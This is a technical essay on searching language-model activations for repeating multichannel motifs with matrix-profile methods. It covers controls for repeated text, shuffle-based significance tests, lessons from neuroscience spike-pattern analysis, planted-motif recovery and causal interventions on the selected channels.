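Nobody appears to have published a search of a neural network's activations with a multichannel matrix profile. Four searches of arXiv and two of the wider web combined "matrix profile", "mSTAMP", "STUMPY" or "time series motif discovery" with terms such as "activations", "hidden states", "embeddings", "transformer", "LSTM" and "language model". None found an example, though they could have missed an application under another name. An analyst who tries the method will have no published error rates and will have to test each motif directly.

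The methods closest to a motif search fix in advance either what to look for or which channels to use. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for LSTMs, a type of network that predates transformers. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold to select a group of hidden units, and the tool finds other places where those units behave similarly. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses sliding windows to measure how far two nearby trajectories of a language model's hidden states diverge. It measures distances across the whole hidden-state space, so it doesn't select channels.

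Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, came closest to finding motifs in a subset of channels. For a word like "cheese", they averaged Llama 3 8B's hidden-state vectors over the word's occurrences and kept the coordinates that stayed within a set tolerance of the average every time. A new vector matched if it was close enough to the average on those coordinates. On new text, the matches predicted where "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" occurred, with few false alarms in any layer.

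Like LAMA, this method uses one set of channels for all occurrences, but it needs labels and processes one token at a time. It also accepts any coordinate that barely changes anywhere in the text, so the set can include coordinates unrelated to the word. A second version needs no labels and learns 2,000 typical vectors per layer from Jane Austen's *Emma*. It compares whole vectors of 4,096 coordinates, so it doesn't select channels.

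### Repeated text

The top motif may show only that a phrase was repeated, because the model processes nearly the same input each time the phrase occurs. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared residual-stream vectors with the vectors that the model produces for the last token alone. These vectors pointed in very similar directions in every model and layer tested. A few huge coordinates could cause this similarity by themselves, but the last token's vector was also often nearly the closest of all the single-token vectors. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full vector.

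Wu and colleagues found that two occurrences of "cheese" produced more similar activity than "cheese" and "ingredient" did, even though the tokeniser had split the two occurrences differently. Switching to sparse features may not remove this similarity between repeated words. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained on single tokens favour surface-level features because their task is to reproduce individual token states.

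The simplest control is to discard pairs of windows whose tokens match. For each pair, the program counts the positions at which both windows have the same token and sets the distance to infinity if the count is too high. It has to do this before choosing nearest neighbours, or a duplicate passage can take the place of a more interesting match. The count takes very little computation, because sliding both windows forward by one step adds one comparison and removes one.

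If any two tokens in a text match one time in a hundred, two unrelated 20-token windows share three or more tokens at the same positions about one time in a thousand. Discarding every pair with at least three shared tokens would therefore remove repeated phrases and very few other pairs. This filter would miss a phrase that starts a token later in one window than in the other, so the program should also compare the windows at small offsets. Comparing the text itself instead of token IDs would catch repeated words that the tokeniser splits differently in different places.

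The control also throws away real mechanisms. Many computations depend on particular wording, and the control would discard most motifs from the neuron groups that Shilov and colleagues found for common phrases. It would keep pairs that share a format but no words, such as two dates, and the analyst would have to decide whether a shared format counts as a finding.

In a milder control, the analyst keeps the repeated phrases but averages each token's activations over many contexts in other text, subtracts that average wherever the token occurs, and searches the remainder for motifs. Averaging is safer than running the token alone, because a token at the start of a text often triggers massive activations. The subtraction removes only the effect of single tokens, so repeated phrases would still match to some extent.

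### Shifting the channels

A motif also has to match better than chance. The white-noise formulas give a rough idea of the chance level, but real channels are smooth, spiky and related to one another. The analyst can measure the level by scrambling the data and repeating the search:

1. Move each channel along by its own random number of steps, and put the values that run off the end back at the beginning.
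2. Run the whole search again with the same m and k, and record the lowest distance.
3. Repeat both steps 99 times.

Each channel keeps its values, smoothness and spikes, but the channels no longer line up. If b of the 99 shuffled runs produce a distance at least as low as the real one, the p-value is

(1 + b) / (99 + 1).

The real recording counts as one of 100 arrangements that would be equally likely if the channels were unrelated. If no shuffled run contains a match at least as close, p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 runs. If two do, p = 0.03. For ten of 4,096 channels in white noise, with 20-step windows and 10,000 steps, the closest matches in the shuffled runs would have distances near 3.1. A motif with r = 0.9 has a distance of about 2.0, well below that. The test needs no further correction for the 50 million pairs of windows, because each shuffled run includes the same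 number of pairs.

Trying several values of k does require a correction. An analyst who tries k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 makes 13 comparisons. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by 13, but with 99 runs the lowest possible corrected p-value is 0.13. Reaching 0.05 would take 259 runs, or about an hour on one graphics card for 10,000 tokens. The same runs provide the chance curve that the elbow rule lacks, since each run gives the best distance for every k.

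The test cannot assess a one-channel motif. Shifting a channel moves both occurrences together, so the same match reappears in almost every shuffled run.

Long duplicates cause a related problem. If a 1,000-token passage occurs twice in a 10,000-token recording, every shifted channel still contains both copies, the same distance apart. At any pair of windows with that spacing, about a tenth of the 4,096 channels would match almost perfectly, and no real ten-channel motif could score better. The analyst should remove long duplicates before the test. Any token filter should also use the token each shifted value originally came from, so that the real and shifted searches exclude the same matches.

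A low p-value shows only that the channels are not independent, which is already known for activations. In the earlier example of a weak signal shared by all 4,096 channels, shifting the channels would break up the signal and lower the best total correlation from about 373 to about 85, so a coincidental repeat would get p = 0.01.

A stricter alternative splits each channel into waves of different frequencies and shifts the phase of each wave by a random amount, using the same shifts in every channel. This preserves the smoothness of each channel and the correlations between channels. It destroys spikes, so it suits ordinary residual-stream coordinates better than neurons.

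Neither method can distinguish a learned mechanism from a repeated phrase, because a repeated phrase also makes many channels repeat at the same tokens. Running the same text through an untrained copy of the model is a partial check. If the untrained model's best motif is as strong as the trained model's, the text and the architecture are enough to explain the match. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison in a small recurrent network and found that recurring states were more diverse after training.

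### Lessons from recorded brain cells

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for longer. *Detection and Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Spike Patterns* (Quaglio, Yegenoglu and colleagues, 2017) describes SPADE, a method for recordings of more than 100 neurons. SPADE searches for groups of cells that repeatedly fire in the same order with the same delays. It divides time into bins of a few milliseconds, marks each cell as active or silent in each bin, and counts every pattern that recurs. It then compares the number of patterns of each size, duration and frequency with the number in shuffled data.

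In *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* (2022), Stella, Bouss and colleagues tested six ways of shuffling. They used 15-minute recordings of around 100 neurons from the motor cortex of each of two macaques reaching for and grasping an object. They split the recordings into 48 parts by type of trial and stage of the movement, and shuffled each part 5,000 times. They also used two statistical models to build artificial recordings with realistic firing rates but no true patterns.

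The table compares the number of significant patterns found with uniform dithering, the most widely used method, and with trial shifting, the method that Stella and colleagues recommend.

| Shuffling method | Artificial data, first model | Artificial data, second model | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform dithering | 522 | 302 | 324 |
| Trial shifting | about 14 | about 9 | 21 |

Uniform dithering moves each spike separately by a small random amount. This often puts two spikes of one cell in the same bin, where SPADE counts them as one. The shuffled data then contain fewer spikes and fewer chance patterns, so the patterns in the original data look significant.

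The equivalent mistake with activations would be to shuffle the individual values in each channel. In the earlier example of smooth channels with 100-step windows, a ten-channel motif needed a correlation of about 0.87 to exceed chance. Shuffling the values would turn the channels into white noise, and a correlation of 0.40 would then appear to be enough.

Trial shifting moves all of a cell's spikes in one trial by the same amount, up to 25 milliseconds in either direction, and draws a new amount for every cell and trial. For activations, the analyst could shift each channel by a few dozen tokens within each document. This would roughly preserve the effect of a document's subject on many channels at once. The amounts must differ between documents, because if a channel moved by the same small amount everywhere, both occurrences of a motif would change in the same way and still match.

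Even with trial shifting, the evidence for real patterns is modest. The real recordings had 21 patterns, compared with 9 to 14 that arose by chance in artificial data. Stella and colleagues consider the real patterns significant, partly because every other method except uniform dithering found nearly the same ones. But some false patterns in the artificial data also passed under every method, so agreement between methods is weak support.

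In the abstract of a later talk, Gruen (2023) reported significant patterns in 19 of 20 recordings from two monkeys, involving only a small fraction of the neurons. At the false-positive rates in the table, an average recording would contain about five to seven patterns by chance. The number of patterns in each recording would therefore be much more informative than the number of recordings with a pattern.

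seqNMF, from Mackevicius, Bahle and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience*, approximates a whole recording as a sum of a few repeating sequences. In 110 neurons from one rat's hippocampus, it found a single sequence, which ran while the rat waited on a running wheel between turns in a maze. In 43 neurons from a second rat, it typically found three, including one for left trials and one for right trials. These matched sequences that other researchers had found by averaging over trials, which is good evidence that the method works on real data. It also found three sequences in 75 neurons of a songbird that had never heard a tutor.

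seqNMF favours sequences that explain a large share of the activity. The single sequence in the first rat explained about 41% of the total power. A ten-channel motif that occurs twice in 10,000 tokens covers only about one hundred-thousandth of the entries in a residual-stream table, so seqNMF would almost certainly ignore it.

### Planting a motif in real activations

A shuffled test estimates false alarms but not how many real motifs the search misses. Experiments with motifs planted among random walks measure this for artificial channels, and an analyst can do the same with real activations. For each of s chosen channels, take a pattern of m steps from the same channel in a different text. Pick two places in the recording, and replace the window at each place with

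mean + standard deviation × (√r × pattern + √(1 − r) × original),

where the pattern and the original window are both z-normalised, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the original window. The two occurrences then have a correlation of about r, while each channel keeps roughly its usual level and variation. Channels that are flat at either place have to be left out.

The analyst then varies s, r and m. For a ten-channel motif, the white-noise requirement for r is 0.76 at m = 20 and 0.40 at m = 100, so the analyst can test values above and below these. With 100 trials at each setting, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

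Each trial needs separate scores for times and channels. The times count as recovered if both reported windows overlap the planted ones by at least half. The channel score is how many of the k reported channels are among the s planted ones. Scoring the channels at the planted windows as well, whether or not the search found them, separates errors in choosing channels from errors in finding the windows. For s = 10, r = 0.8 and m = 20, white noise would leave only about eight or nine of the ten channels correct even with the right pair of windows.

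Planting two 20-step patterns changes only 78 windows, so in each trial the program can keep the results for all pairs of unchanged windows and redo about 1% of the work. If the recording already contains a stronger motif, the planted one will never come first, so its rank among the top motifs is a better measure than whether it comes first.

Mackevicius and colleagues varied the kind and amount of noise. Some neurons skipped an occurrence, fired at random times, or fired early or late, and some occurrences ran at a different speed. At intermediate levels of random firing, seqNMF could find a sequence that occurred only three times. For text, the most relevant variation is a delay of a token or two in part of the pattern, as an extra word would cause. mSTAMP will probably perform poorly on patterns with such delays.

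A planted pattern is artificial because the model did not compute it. An analyst can instead write text that should trigger a known mechanism. A good target would be the 28 neurons that Shilov and colleagues cite as performing addition in one layer. The text could contain an arithmetic problem in one place and a question about months in another, with few words in common. A search of that layer should return those two places and many of the 28 neurons. If it misses this known mechanism, there is little reason to trust an unfamiliar motif it finds.

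### Checking new text

A motif found in one text should recur in another. To test this, the analyst averages the motif's two occurrences in each selected channel to make a template, then compares the template with every window of the new text in the same channels.

This test is much easier to pass than the original search, because the analyst no longer chooses the channels or compares every pair of windows. For a fixed template with ten channels and 20-step windows, the best chance match in 10,000 steps of white noise has an average correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.76 in the search. With 100,000 steps, it rises only to about 0.33. If the original occurrences correlated with each other at 0.8, a new one should correlate with the template at about 0.84. The actual correlation will usually be somewhat lower, because the search favours pairs whose noise happened to agree.

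seqNMF's significance test suggests how to set the threshold for real data. Mackevicius and colleagues compared each sequence with held-out data and measured whether a few moments matched it unusually well. They then shifted each neuron's part of the sequence by a random amount and repeated the comparison. The same procedure works for a motif template and doesn't require repeating the search.

Checking new data matters because a search can find different patterns every time. *Microendoscopic calcium imaging in motor cortices of macaques during rest and movement* looked for sequences of two or more cells that recurred at least four times in ten minutes and had a probability below 5% of occurring at random. In one session, it found 8 sequences in the first ten minutes of rest, 13 in the next ten, and 9 during a reaching task, and the three sets differed. Brain activity may have changed between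 the two periods of rest, but chance patterns would also have differed.

For activations, the new text should come from different documents and not share standard passages with the old text. The analyst also has to read the matches, since a phrase common in the first text may also be common in the second. Wu and colleagues tested whether a recurring state could reflect a story's structure. They used 20 stories in which someone visits a place that serves food, buys something, eats it and reacts, along with 13 control stories. The state reappeared at the ends of sentences in new stories with the same structure, but not in new controls. Text with the same structure but different wording is a better test than more text from the same source.

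A rare motif's failure to recur is harder to interpret. A motif that occurs twice in 10,000 tokens might easily be absent from the next 10,000, but it should occur about 20 times in 100,000.

### Changing the selected channels

A recurring pattern may have no effect on what the model does. Wu and colleagues tested for an effect by changing the coordinates they had selected for a word. When they set those coordinates at one position in a prompt to the word's average values, Llama 3 tended to write about the word's topic. Setting the coordinates to zero could make it avoid the word, even when the prompt encouraged its use.

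Testing a motif requires changing the activations across its whole window. The analyst finds new occurrences with the template, sets each selected channel to its average value at all m tokens, and measures how much the probabilities of the following tokens change. Average values are safer than zeros because zero may be far outside a channel's normal range. The reverse test copies the motif's values into the activations for unrelated text and checks whether the model then behaves as it does after a real occurrence.

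Both tests need comparisons because large changes to any channels can disturb a model, as disabling BERT's outlier coordinates did. The analyst can make changes of the same size in 99 random sets of k channels with similar variation, then calculate a p-value with the formula used for shuffled runs. It is equally important to change the selected channels at other times. If the effect is just as large at those times, the channels matter to the model in general, but there is no evidence that the motif does.

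If nothing changes, the motif may still be part of a real computation, because neurons in other layers can compensate, as in the "an" group. The analyst could repeat the search across several layers and change all the selected channels together.
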